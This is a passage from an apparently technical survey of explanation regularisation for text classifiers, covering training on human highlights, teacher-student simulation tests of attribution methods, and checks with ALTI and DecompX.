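| Order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 55.3 |

As the punctuation example predicts, training on highlights brought no gain in-domain and some large gains elsewhere. But the distance that worked best for inference worked worst for sentiment, where it did more harm than good. Even the 5.7-point gain on full-length film reviews is less certain than it looks, because accuracy there without highlights had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across the three runs.

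The appendix shows that, at the settings Joshi and colleagues adopted, the mean absolute error fell by only 1.3% from its highest to its lowest point during training. The attributions had hardly moved towards the highlights, so it is doubtful that closer agreement with people caused the improvement in accuracy.

Highlighting also took less time than labelling new texts. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk took an average of 141 seconds to label a text, 110 to highlight a text whose label was known, and 263 to do both. For a classifier that started with 1,000 labelled texts, half an hour of highlighting improved out-of-domain accuracy about as much as 24 hours of labelling. Joshi and colleagues converted these times to 49 highlighted texts and about 1,850 newly labelled ones. The benefit of further highlights levelled off after about five hours.

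The choice of which texts to highlight made a large difference. A classifier trained with highlights for only 5% of the training texts, those where an ordinary model's highest attribution was lowest, scored 96.5% on full-length film reviews. That was slightly more than with highlights for all the training texts. Using highlights for the half of the training texts on which the ordinary model was least confident lowered the score to 76.7%, from 89.8% with no highlights.

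Annotators may not need to mark individual texts. Joshi and colleagues merged two published lists of sentiment words and treated every listed word as highlighted. This gave slightly higher out-of-domain accuracy than human rationales for the same texts, which raises the question of how much the exact choice of words matters.

People can also list words that a classifier should ignore. Hate speech classifiers often react to words such as "Muslim" or "gay" even in harmless posts. Joshi and colleagues penalised attributions to such words while training on posts from a white-supremacist forum. With the order loss, accuracy on posts from another site, Gab, rose from 89.4% to 92.8%. The gap in false alarms between posts that mentioned these groups and posts in general, summed over the groups, fell from 1.09 to 0.59. The other four distances made this gap larger.

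Hartmann and Sonntag also report that Stacey and colleagues improved inference models in a 2022 study by regularising them with both highlights and free-text explanations. The two kinds worked about equally well. Hartmann and Sonntag suspect this is because the e-SNLI instructions encouraged annotators to use the highlighted words in their free-text explanations.

### Training attention for hate speech detection

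Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) used the attention penalty more recently in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. They trained BERT with their method, Supervised Rational Attention, on HateXplain, about 20,000 English posts labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech. The penalty is the mean squared error between the highlights and the attention weights at the special token whose vector BERT classifies. With λ set to 10, it applies to a single attention unit in one layer, and only to offensive or hateful posts with highlights.

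The trained attention matched the highlights much better than earlier models did. Eilertsen and colleagues counted a match when the words marked by both the model and the annotators made up more than half of the words marked by either. Their model had an F1 score of 0.539 based on these matches. The best earlier model scored 0.222, and an earlier BERT model with trained attention scored 0.120. Their model's accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary BERT.

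The abstract also describes the explanations as more faithful, but the deletion tests support this only in part. Sufficiency was −0.013, the best of the BERT models. Comprehensiveness was 0.417, the worst of the BERT models, with ordinary BERT and its untrained attention at 0.447. The difference was larger on a Portuguese dataset, where the trained attention scored 0.454 and LIME scored 0.909 on an ordinary classifier built from the same pretrained model.

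Another reason for caution is that the classifier's F1 score on the labels stayed about the same as λ rose from 0 to 100, while the match with the highlights rose from 0.019 to 0.572. BERT has 144 attention heads, and training one of them to attend to the highlighted words need not change what the others contribute to the classification. One of the examples is also unconvincing. In a post that tells immigrants to go back where they came from but adds "I don't hate all immigrants", ordinary BERT attended most to "you", "go" and "back". The trained model attended to "hate" and "all", which come from the writer's denial.

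*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) uses the same approach with highlights from experts, who marked the words that express moral judgements about matters such as harm or loyalty.

### Which highlights help

Carton and colleagues asked why training on highlights so often fails to raise accuracy. They used three tasks in which a model reads a text and judges a statement about it. In MultiRC the statement is an answer to a question about a passage, in FEVER it is a claim to check against Wikipedia, and in e-SNLI it is a sentence that may follow from another.

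Carton and colleagues first gave an ordinary trained BERT only the words that people had highlighted. On MultiRC, its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, so the highlights contained useful information. The advantage disappeared when they removed about 40% of the highlighted words at random. Adding the same number of irrelevant words lowered accuracy much less. A model that learns to predict highlights should therefore be penalized more for missing a relevant word than for including an irrelevant one, but the usual loss penalizes both mistakes equally.

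Some of the highlights were not useful. For 26% of the MultiRC examples, BERT gave the wrong answer when it saw only the highlighted text, though it would have answered about a quarter of these correctly from the full passage. On e-SNLI, after some training on highlighted text, BERT's accuracy from the highlights alone was close to 100%, probably because the annotators had followed different instructions for each label. BERT can then predict the label from the pattern of highlighting, which doesn't help on texts that nobody has highlighted.

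Carton and colleagues tried four changes to the select-then-predict design. They gave highlighted tokens more weight in the loss, selected whole sentences instead of single tokens, and ignored highlights that led BERT to the wrong answer. They also tagged each token as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant ones.

| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
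| Select-then-predict, no human rationales | 67.2% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Select-then-predict, human rationales | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Best version with the changes | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

Human rationales alone helped the standard design on only one of the three tasks. The best version improved on ordinary BERT by 3.1 points on MultiRC and 1.3 on FEVER, while the gain on e-SNLI was too small to be statistically significant. Each result is the best of many variants, 72 for MultiRC and FEVER and 36 for e-SNLI, so part of the gain may come from selecting the highest score. Giving highlighted tokens extra weight helped most reliably. Ignoring misleading highlights did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy, perhaps because it left fewer examples to learn from.

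The three best models all tagged the unimportant words instead of hiding them. The classifier therefore sees the whole text and can recover when the selector misses an important word. But as Carton and colleagues acknowledge, there is then little guarantee that it bases its answer on the words tagged as important.

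## Human highlights and attributions as training material for a second model

Highlights for training can come from an attribution method instead of a person. A developer can take the method's top-scoring words and train a second classifier on them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) uses this to test attribution methods. If a method correctly identifies what a classifier relies on, its highlights should help a second classifier learn to imitate the first. The final version of the paper came out in April 2022, and its results are for BERT and LSTM models.

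### A student that imitates a teacher

The classifier being explained is called the teacher, and the one that imitates it is called the student. The test has four steps:

1. The teacher labels a set of texts, and an attribution method highlights words in each one.
2. One student trains on the texts and the teacher's labels.
3. Another student trains on the same texts and labels, plus the highlights.
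4. Both students label new texts, without any highlights.

The correct labels play no part. A student is scored on how often it gives the same label as the teacher, including when the teacher is wrong. If f_T and f_S are the labels from the teacher and the student, the simulation accuracy over m test texts is

$$A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_x \mathbb{1}\big[f_S(x) = f_T(x)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. The value of the explanations is the simulation accuracy with highlights minus the simulation accuracy without them.

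In the punctuation example, suppose the teacher uses only the sentiment word (a = 4, b = 0), and the word and the punctuation agree in every review the student trains on. With weight decay and no highlights, the student learns a = b = 2. If the word and the punctuation disagree in 20% of the test reviews, the student's score on those is 0, so it guesses and matches the teacher on half of them. Its overall agreement with the teacher is 80% + 10% = 90%. Highlights on the sentiment word can move the student to a = 4 and b = 0, which raises agreement by 10 points, to 100%. Highlights on the punctuation can move it to a = 0 and b = 4, which lowers agreement to 80%.

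If the teacher relied on the punctuation instead, highlights on the punctuation would help, although no person would have chosen them. So in this example, highlights score well on the test for being faithful to the teacher rather than plausible to people.

### Keeping the label out of the explanation

Earlier tests of this kind let the student see explanations at test time, and those explanations can easily reveal the label. For example, an explanation could highlight the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one. A student that sees the highlights could then match the teacher perfectly without reading the review. A selector can leak the label in the same way by keeping a comma for one label and "the" for the other. Pruthi and colleagues point out that even genuine explanations can reveal the label like this, so a high score might be weak evidence of their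 quality.

Hiding the highlights at test time removes the advantage. During training, any code in the highlights only gives the student the label, which it already has. New reviews come without highlights, so the student has to classify them from the text alone.

Pruthi and colleagues tested a version of this trick by highlighting the first 10% of the tokens in positive reviews and the next 10% in negative ones. With 1,000 training reviews, a BERT student trained on these highlights agreed with its teacher on 82.8% of test reviews, compared with 91.5% for a student trained without highlights. Agreement presumably fell because training drew the student's attention towards the opening of the review.

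Another loophole is that an explanation could list all the teacher's parameters, which would let the student copy the teacher exactly. Pruthi and colleagues therefore allow only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words, and include students built differently from the teacher.

### Human highlights

Before testing attribution methods, Pruthi and colleagues checked that student models could learn from highlights made by human teachers. The labels and highlights came from film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated in 2007. The students were BERT models, trained either with attention regularisation, which penalises the gap between the student's attention and the highlights, or with joint training, where the student also predicts the highlights.

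| Training reviews | No highlights | Joint training | Attention regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5% | 75.2% | 81.5% |
| 900 | 79.0% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| 1,200 | 81.1% | 82.5% | 84.0% |

With attention regularisation, the student did slightly better when trained on 600 highlighted reviews than on 1,200 reviews with only labels. The gain from highlights shrank from 6.0 points to 2.9 as the number of reviews doubled, which may partly explain why researchers with larger datasets often found no benefit. Joint training didn't help with 600 reviews. Pruthi and colleagues think it needs more examples because the student first has to learn to predict the highlights.

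Pruthi and colleagues also damaged the highlights by removing the mark from each highlighted token with a probability between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1, and trained a student at each level. The correlation between the amount of damage and the student's accuracy was −0.72, so worse highlights generally produced less accurate students. The researchers admit that this is a simple notion of quality. It covers missing highlights, but not highlights on the wrong words.

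Highlights also helped BERT answer questions about a passage, and more detailed explanations helped more. Annotators had matched phrases in the question with phrases in the passage that referred to the same thing. With 500 examples, the student's F1 score was 28.9 without explanations and 31.2 when attention regularisation treated the matched phrases as plain highlights. It was 37.3 when the loss also rewarded attention from each question phrase to its match in the passage.

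### Attributions from a BERT classifier

In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT classifier that was trained on IMDB and labelled 93.5% of reviews correctly. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven attribution methods, each highlighting the 10% of tokens it scored highest. One of these methods, layer conductance, extends integrated gradients to the units inside one layer of the network. The table gives the simulation accuracy of BERT students the same size as the teacher.

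| Highlights | Attention regularisation, 1,000 reviews | Attention regularisation, 2,000 | Joint training, 4,000 | Joint training, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Random | 90.6% | 92.4% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Saliency (L2) | 91.6% | 92.4% | 94.3% | 94.2% |
| Input × gradient | 91.7% | 92.2% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0% | 93.4% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
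| Layer conductance | 92.3% | 93.5% | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 96.6% |

Attention ranked first in every column and integrated gradients ranked second. The second model imitated the first better when trained on 1,000 reviews with attention highlights than on 2,000 reviews without highlights. LIME and saliency, two of the most popular methods, made almost no difference under attention regularisation. Many of the other gaps are too small to interpret. With joint training on 4,000 reviews, for example, random highlights beat no highlights by half a point, about as much as most of the real methods did.

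LIME's settings may have hurt its results. Pruthi and colleagues made only twice as many altered copies of each review as it had tokens, so a 200-token review got 400 copies instead of the default 5,000.

The methods highlighted very different words. LIME shared 11% to 16% of its choices with each of the other methods, slightly more than the roughly 10% that two random selections of 10% of the tokens would share. Integrated gradients and layer conductance, which are closely related, shared 49%, but every other pair shared 30% or less. Integrated gradients and attention, the two best methods for BERT students, shared 24%, or about five of the 20 tokens each would highlight in a 200-token review.

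### Why human highlights and attributions cannot be ranked

The 6.0 points gained from human highlights and the 2.4 points gained from attention come from different experiments, so they don't show that people are better teachers. The student learned to predict people's labels for the reviews from 2007 in the highlights experiment, but BERT's labels for IMDB reviews in the attention experiment. BERT's labels may be easier for another BERT model to reproduce.

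The baselines also leave different amounts of room for improvement. The student trained on 600 reviews without highlights was wrong 24.5% of the time, and human highlights removed about 24% of those errors. The BERT teacher's student disagreed with its teacher on only 8.5% of reviews, and attention removed about 28% of those disagreements. Attention therefore gave the larger relative improvement, even though its gain in percentage points was smaller.

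A fair comparison of human highlights and attributions would need the same teacher, the same texts and the same number of highlighted words for both. Pruthi and colleagues did not run that experiment. Even in such an experiment, human highlights would show why people chose a label, which may not be why BERT predicted it.

### LIME and the deletion tests

Lu and colleagues reported their crowdworkers' scores alongside sufficiency and comprehensiveness results from Pruthi and colleagues, who ran both tests on this same teacher. The tests measure how the teacher responds when words are deleted. LIME did best on both, ahead of attention and integrated gradients, even though it had barely helped BERT students under attention regularisation.

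Pruthi and colleagues argue that LIME has an advantage in the deletion tests because its scores also come from the classifier's outputs on texts with missing words. The student test doesn't need such texts unless the attribution method creates them.

The two kinds of ranking were moderately similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.39, but the correlation depended heavily on the student. For a larger BERT student with attention regularisation, it was −0.06 with sufficiency and 0.00 with comprehensiveness. For an LSTM student without attention, it was 0.76 with sufficiency and 0.48 with comprehensiveness.

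The student test is imperfect evidence of faithfulness because the teacher is usually right, so anything that teaches the student about sentiment also brings it closer to the teacher. A method that ignored the teacher and highlighted common sentiment words might therefore do well. Measuring agreement only on reviews that the teacher got wrong would help show whether the student had learned about the teacher or just about sentiment, but Pruthi and colleagues report only overall agreement.

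### Does the test favour attention?

When the highlights come from the teacher's attention, attention regularisation trains a BERT student to copy a quantity that the student also computes. This could give attention an advantage unrelated to how well it explains the teacher.

Pruthi and colleagues reply that attention also ranked first with joint training, which does not act directly on the student's attention. They also trained LSTM students without attention.

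| Highlights | LSTM without attention, 4,000 reviews | LSTM without attention, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 85.1% |
| Random | 75.8% | 86.4% |
| Label code (first or next 10% of tokens) | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| LIME | 77.1% | 87.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 78.8% | 87.3% |
| Layer conductance | 79.5% | 87.4% |
| Attention | 78.1% | 88.3% |

Attention was still useful to these students, which answers the simplest version of the objection. However, it came third with 4,000 reviews, and second to layer conductance when Pruthi and colleagues gave the LSTM attention and regularised it on 1,000 reviews. It led clearly only when the student was a BERT model like the teacher.

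The results with 4,000 reviews also undermine the claim that the test cannot be gamed. Attention raised agreement by 7.0 points, and the label code raised it by 6.3 even though it contains no information about the teacher's reasons. This may be because the student has to infer the label to predict which tokens are highlighted, so joint training also trains it further on the main task. Random highlights added 4.7 points, so they are a fairer baseline than no highlights. Attention gained only 2.3 points over them.

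Changing the LSTM's size and training settings barely affected the ranking of the methods (the average rank correlation was 0.95). Changing the type of student or the way it learned affected the ranking more (the average was 0.52), so Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several kinds of student.

More recent work on translation supports the concern about attention. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, inserted a teacher's attributions directly into a student's attention. For German to English, this raised the student's BLEU score (overlap with a reference translation, up to 100) from 25.8 to 45.8 with attention, 35.4 with integrated gradients and 33.8 with saliency. They then trained another transformer to reproduce each method's attributions. Methods whose three top-scoring source tokens it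 reproduced more accurately had also helped the student more, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97. An attribution method may therefore do well in such tests partly because its scores are easy for a transformer to learn.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also gave their student models attributions at test time, computed from the translation the students had to produce. This reintroduces the leak that Pruthi and colleagues had prevented. Nourbakhsh and colleagues accept this as an idealised setting and use the scores only to compare methods.

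### People as students

Pruthi and colleagues also tried the test on 30 crowdworkers, divided into three groups. Each worker saw 40 film reviews with the BERT teacher's labels and highlights, then guessed the teacher's labels for 20 more reviews without highlights. Half the reviews were ones the teacher had misclassified, so that workers could not succeed just by judging sentiment correctly.

The average simulation accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.14, for random highlights against attention). The study could have detected only a large effect, because it had about ten workers per group and large differences between workers. It provides no evidence that attributions help people predict a classifier's output, but it does not show that random highlights are better.

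Unlike the workers, the BERT students had at least 1,000 examples and no prior opinions about films. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to work out a model's behaviour from a few fixed examples, and suggest letting them try their own inputs. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points to the gap between the human and automated results, and argues for simulated users that receive the same information a person would. A ranking based on trained students may be a poor guide to which explanations people will find useful.

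### Later uses of the test

Pruthi and colleagues suggested training an explanation method to produce the explanations that help a student model most. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) took up this idea and assumed that good explanations make a student better at simulating its teacher.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applied the test to current language models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The teachers were three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen2.5-3B. A perturbation method found the sentence or word that most affected the teacher's answer, and a template turned the result into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". One copy of the student learned only the teacher's answers, while another also learned to write the explanations. Neither copy saw the teacher's explanations at test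 time.

Training on these attributions changed exact agreement with the teacher by −1.0 to +0.2 points. Training on the reasoning the teacher wrote before answering raised it by 15.3 points for a Llama teacher and 3.3 points for a Mistral teacher.

The same attributions looked much better in a test that allowed explanations at prediction time. A separate language model, GPT-5-mini, was prompted to predict each teacher's answer to a second question about the passage. Giving it the top-ranked sentence for the first question raised its exact-match score by 9.9 to 16.9 points. But the prompts in the paper's appendix do not include the passage, so the sentence may have helped by supplying facts from it. For the Llama teacher, even a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top-ranked one.

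## Checking trained classifiers with a different attribution method

When explanation regularisation lowers the explanation loss, the guided attribution moves closer to the human highlights. The classifier may still not rely more on the highlighted words, because training may have changed only the quantity that the loss measures. Ferreira and colleagues (COLING, January 2025) point out that earlier work had mostly checked the guided attribution alone. They repeated the check with non-guided attribution methods, which were not used in training. If a classifier relies more on the highlighted words, these methods should also give those words higher scores.

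### How attention can match the highlights while a shortcut remains

The punctuation example shows how a classifier could pass the first check and fail the second. Suppose a two-layer transformer computes s = 2g + 2p, so the sentiment word and the final punctuation mark count equally. In the first layer, the sentiment word's position attends to the punctuation mark and adds the mark's information to its own vector. In the second layer, the special token that represents the whole text attends only to the sentiment word's position. The vector at that position now contains both g and p, so the classification head (the last part of the network, which computes class scores) can still compute 2g + 2p.

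Top-layer attention is 1 at the sentiment word and 0 at the punctuation mark, matching the human highlight, so the explanation loss is 0. But "a wonderful film" followed by a full stop still scores 2 − 2 = 0, as it did before training on highlights.

Top-layer attention is a local method, meaning that it uses only one layer. Global methods take in the whole network. One of them is attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema's *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). It averages each layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, to allow for the residual connections, and multiplies the results together:

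$$R = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2\,\hat A_1 \qquad \hat A_l = 0.5\,A_l + 0.5\,I$$

The special token's row of R contains one score per input token. In the example, half of the special token's top-layer weight goes to the position of the sentiment word, and half of that position's first-layer weight goes to the punctuation mark. Rollout therefore gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the mark and the same to the sentiment word, which exposes the shortcut. (The other 0.5 stays with the special token, if it attended only to itself in the first layer.)

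Training could only bring the mark's score down to 0 by closing every attention path from the mark to the special token, which would also stop the classifier from using the mark. Ferreira and colleagues make the same point with derivatives. The derivative of rollout contains a term for the attention in each lower layer, so the explanation loss acts on those layers directly, whereas the derivative of top-layer attention has no such term.

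A high rollout score tells us much less than a score of 0, because it shows only that information could have travelled along a path, not that the classifier used it. In deletion tests on a BERT sentiment classifier, *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) reports a comprehensiveness of 0.074 for rollout and 0.204 for saliency.

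### ALTI and DecompX

Ferreira and colleagues relied mainly on two stronger global methods for the check. One is ALTI, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It replaces each attention weight with a measure of how close a token's contribution is to the layer's output vector, then multiplies these measures across layers, as rollout does. Its comprehensiveness in the test above was 0.317.

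DecompX (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) splits every vector inside the network into one part for each input token and carries the parts separately through all the layers. If it also carries them through the classification head, the parts add up to the class score. If the head is left out, a token's attribution is the length of its part of the special token's final vector.

Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in short film-review sentences and averaged BERT's accuracy over different amounts of masking. Average accuracy fell to 41% with DecompX, 58% with ALTI and 67% with input × gradient, so DecompX was the best at finding the words BERT relied on. ALTI and DecompX take too much time and memory to serve as guided attributions, so Ferreira and colleagues used them only for analysis.

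### Training with a fixed λ

Ferreira and colleagues trained BigBird-RoBERTa-base, a variant of RoBERTa for long texts, on the 6,920 training sentences of SST-2 (the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank). They guided top-layer attention, rollout or input × gradient, with mean absolute error as the distance and λ set to 1. They trained each kind of classifier with 15 random seeds.

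The table gives the plausibility AUC on held-out SST-2 sentences. Each row is a kind of training, and each column is a method of checking it.

| Guided attribution | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 27.9% | 50.7% | 59.0% | 58.5% |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6% | 27.9% | 50.6% | 64.5% | 58.4% |
| Rollout | 37.0% | 28.7% | 50.8% | 60.2% | 58.6% |
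| Input × gradient | 44.6% | 27.6% | 53.8% | 61.7% | 58.0% |

In the ordinary classifier, top-layer attention ranked highlighted words below other words more often than not. Guiding this attention raised its AUC by 43 points, but the AUC of DecompX with the classification head did not change. Someone who checked only the attention would have concluded that the training worked very well.

Two further comparisons agree with the DecompX results. Ferreira and colleagues measured how much each attribution method's token rankings differed between an ordinary classifier and one trained with guided attention. Except for rankings based on attention itself, the differences were mostly no larger than those between two ordinary classifiers trained from different seeds. They also computed the AUC at each layer and found that guiding attention changed it only at the top layer, as in the two-layer example.

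ALTI is a partial exception, with a rise of 5.5 points. The classifier may now rely slightly more on the highlighted words. But ALTI's scores depend on the top layer's attention weights, which training changed, so some of the rise could have occurred without any change in what the classifier relies on.

Guiding rollout or input × gradient hardly changed even the guided attribution. To find out why, Ferreira and colleagues trained some models on the explanation loss alone. For rollout, this loss fell to 0.032, compared with 0.064 when they trained on both losses. They then tried values of λ up to 100. As the explanation loss fell to its minimum, the classification loss rose, more so for rollout than for attention. If relying on the highlighted words helped the classifier predict the label, the two losses should have fallen together.

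Researchers still often treat guided attention as the classifier's explanation. Eilertsen and colleagues present the words with the highest trained attention weights as the reasons for a decision. They reported a better match with human highlights, but they would have seen the same match whether the classifier relied on the highlighted words or worked like the two-layer example. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reimplements their method and also uses the trained attention as the explanation, calling it a "practical and widely adopted proxy".

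### Did accuracy improve?

Ferreira and colleagues tested the classifiers on 399 full-length film reviews and on 5,000 texts each from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon. Guiding attention raised the average F1 score on the film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1. It added 0.7 points on both Yelp and IMDB and 0.2 on Amazon, but did not change the score on the SST-2 test set.

The gain on film reviews is the largest, at 2.1 points, but it could be due to chance. Scores there varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points for the ordinary classifier and 2.4 with guided attention. With 15 runs of each, the gain is about 1.6 times its standard error. The smaller gain on Yelp is more certain, at about 2.4 times its standard error.

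Much of the improvement in the averages came from fewer bad runs. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that explanation regularisation may make training less likely to produce a classifier that does poorly on unfamiliar texts. This would help anyone who trains a single classifier and cannot test it on such texts first. But DecompX attributions show no sign that these classifiers relied more on plausible words, so greater reliance on them is a poor explanation for the gain.

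### Forcing the explanation loss down

The joint loss lets training trade one goal for the other. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers with a limit on the explanation loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{cls}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b$$

Here θ stands for all the classifier's parameters, and b is the limit, which was set close to the lowest value that training on the explanation loss alone had reached. For rollout, the limit on held-out sentences was 0.031.

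To enforce the limit, the software minimises L_cls + λ(L_expl − b) and adjusts λ during training. λ rises while the explanation loss is above b, which strengthens the penalty, and falls when the loss is below b. Ferreira and colleagues chose the version of the classifier with the lowest classification loss among those whose explanation loss on held-out sentences was less than 1.1 times b. None of the runs with a fixed λ had met the limit.

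The constraint changed the plausibility AUC on SST-2 as follows.

| Guided attribution | AUC of the guided method | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX with head | DecompX without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.7% | 59.0% | 58.5% | 57.5% |
| Top-layer attention | 87.6% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 57.6% | 56.8% |
| Rollout | 89.1% | 67.6% | 87.9% | 76.9% | 81.3% |
| Input × gradient | 81.5% | 81.5% | 74.8% | 61.3% | 64.8% |

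Constrained attention matched the highlights even better than before, but both versions of DecompX still scored slightly lower than they did for the ordinary classifier. Constrained rollout raised the AUC of every method, and this time the AUC rose throughout the network, not only in the top layer.

DecompX provides the best evidence that the classifiers with constrained rollout relied more on the highlighted words. The increase was larger with ALTI, but ALTI combines layers the way rollout does, so it is less independent of the training. The 76.9% for DecompX with the classification head is more informative than the 81.3% without it. Modarressi and colleagues found that leaving out the head weakened DecompX more in masking tests than leaving out each layer's feed-forward part, because the head determines which information affects which class.

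The F1 scores went the other way.

| Training | SST-2 test set | Film reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention, λ = 1 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Attention, constrained | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, constrained | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Input × gradient, constrained | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

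Constrained rollout lowered the score on all five datasets. The 1.4-point drop on film reviews could be due to chance, but each of the other four drops is at least four times its standard error. Input × gradient did even worse out of domain, although its training was so unstable that only about one run in three both met the limit and learned to classify.

The attention results are also hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of why training on highlights helps. The constraint brought attention closer to the highlights, but the gains on unfamiliar texts disappeared.

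In these experiments, better out-of-domain accuracy did not come from greater reliance on plausible words. Accuracy rose when DecompX showed no change in reliance and fell when it showed a large increase. Across individual runs, neither plausibility AUC (on SST-2 or the out-of-domain texts) nor the F1 score on SST-2 predicted which classifiers would do well out of domain, so a developer could not have picked out the best ones in advance.

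### Why relying on plausible words might lower accuracy

The constraint requires the attribution to be spread evenly over the highlighted words, so any harm it causes doesn't show that relying on plausible words is harmful in general. For example, in the opening "this film is extraordinarily horrendous", suppose the last two words are highlighted and each has a target of 0.5. A classifier with an attribution of 1 for "horrendous" and 0 for everything else has a mean absolute error of 0.2, although "horrendous" is an excellent reason for the label. A classifier with an attribution of 1 for "film" and 0 for everything else has an error of 0.4. A strict limit on the error would rule out both classifiers.

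The highlights may also be part of the problem. They were built from phrase ratings, using a procedure from Carton, Rathore and Tan's *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020). That paper found that RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 sentences fell when it was given only the highlighted words, whereas highlights that people had marked in film reviews raised its accuracy. A classifier that has to ignore the other words in SST-2 therefore loses useful evidence. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that researchers need to find out how much extra plausibility is desirable and which parts of the network to regularise.

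### How far the result extends

The evidence on reliance is weakest for the full-length film reviews, because they were too long for ALTI and DecompX. Input × gradient was the only global method Ferreira and colleagues could use on these reviews that they had not guided during training. Its AUC rose only from 58.1% to 59.3% with constrained rollout. The constraint clearly changed the classifiers' behaviour on SST-2, but it may have had little effect on which words they relied on in long reviews.

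Ferreira and colleagues filled part of this gap with 50 short Yelp reviews. A Llama 3 model suggested highlights, which the researchers corrected by hand. On these reviews, the AUC of DecompX without the head rose from 60.3% to 67.9%, about a third of the increase on SST-2. The drop in F1 on Yelp therefore came with greater reliance on plausible words, though the evidence covers only 50 texts.

All the experiments used one pretrained model and one task. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to give a different result, since their questions apply to explanation regularisation in general. The two-layer example partly supports this view, because any transformer can move information between positions before the top layer. The example does not show how often training produces such a classifier, which could depend on the model and the data.

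Later work has tested more models, but only for accuracy, so it does not show what those models relied on. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared four models on six datasets, with and without an attention penalty. Training on highlights sometimes improved classification on unfamiliar topics, including for BERT, but the results varied with the task and the model, so it is risky to generalise from BigBird-RoBERTa's gains.

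The checking methods also have weaknesses. DecompX approximates each curved function in the network by a straight line through the origin, with the slope chosen to give the right output for the text being explained. It also has to divide joint effects between words, such as the effect of "not good", and completeness does not determine the split.

AUC can also miss a change in reliance, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the punctuation classifier changes from s = 3g + p to s = 4g. The review with the unexpected full stop now scores 4 instead of 2, but the sentiment word still ranks first, so the AUC stays at 100%. This is less of a concern at an AUC of 58.5%, where a large shift towards the highlighted words should have changed many rankings.

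A more direct test would be to delete the highlighted words and see whether the trained classifier's confidence falls further than the ordinary one's. Ferreira and colleagues ran deletion tests only on the ordinary classifier, and DecompX and ALTI performed best. Comparing two classifiers this way would need care, because Carton, Rathore and Tan found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend heavily on the model and can keep changing during training after accuracy has settled. They suggest scaling both measures by the difference between the model's output for the full text and for an empty one.

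## Do the highlighted words have to be the right ones?

Ferreira and colleagues found that guiding a classifier's attention towards highlighted words sometimes improved its accuracy on unfamiliar texts, although it did not seem to rely on those words more than before. If so, the choice of words may hardly matter. One way to test this is to guide attention towards the wrong words and see whether accuracy still improves.

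Researchers first tested this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. Some training methods for this task push the model to rely on the regions that people marked as relevant. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) reports similar results when random importance scores replaced people's marks, even when those scores changed on every pass through the training data. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, ran the same kind of control on text classifiers.

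### Guiding attention towards random words

They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, on three tasks. For sentiment analysis, they used the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had highlighted, plus the shorter SST sentences. The other tasks were hate speech detection on HateXplain and stance detection, where the classifier decides whether a comment is for or against a topic. They trained each model on 100, 200 or 500 texts, or on the full training set.

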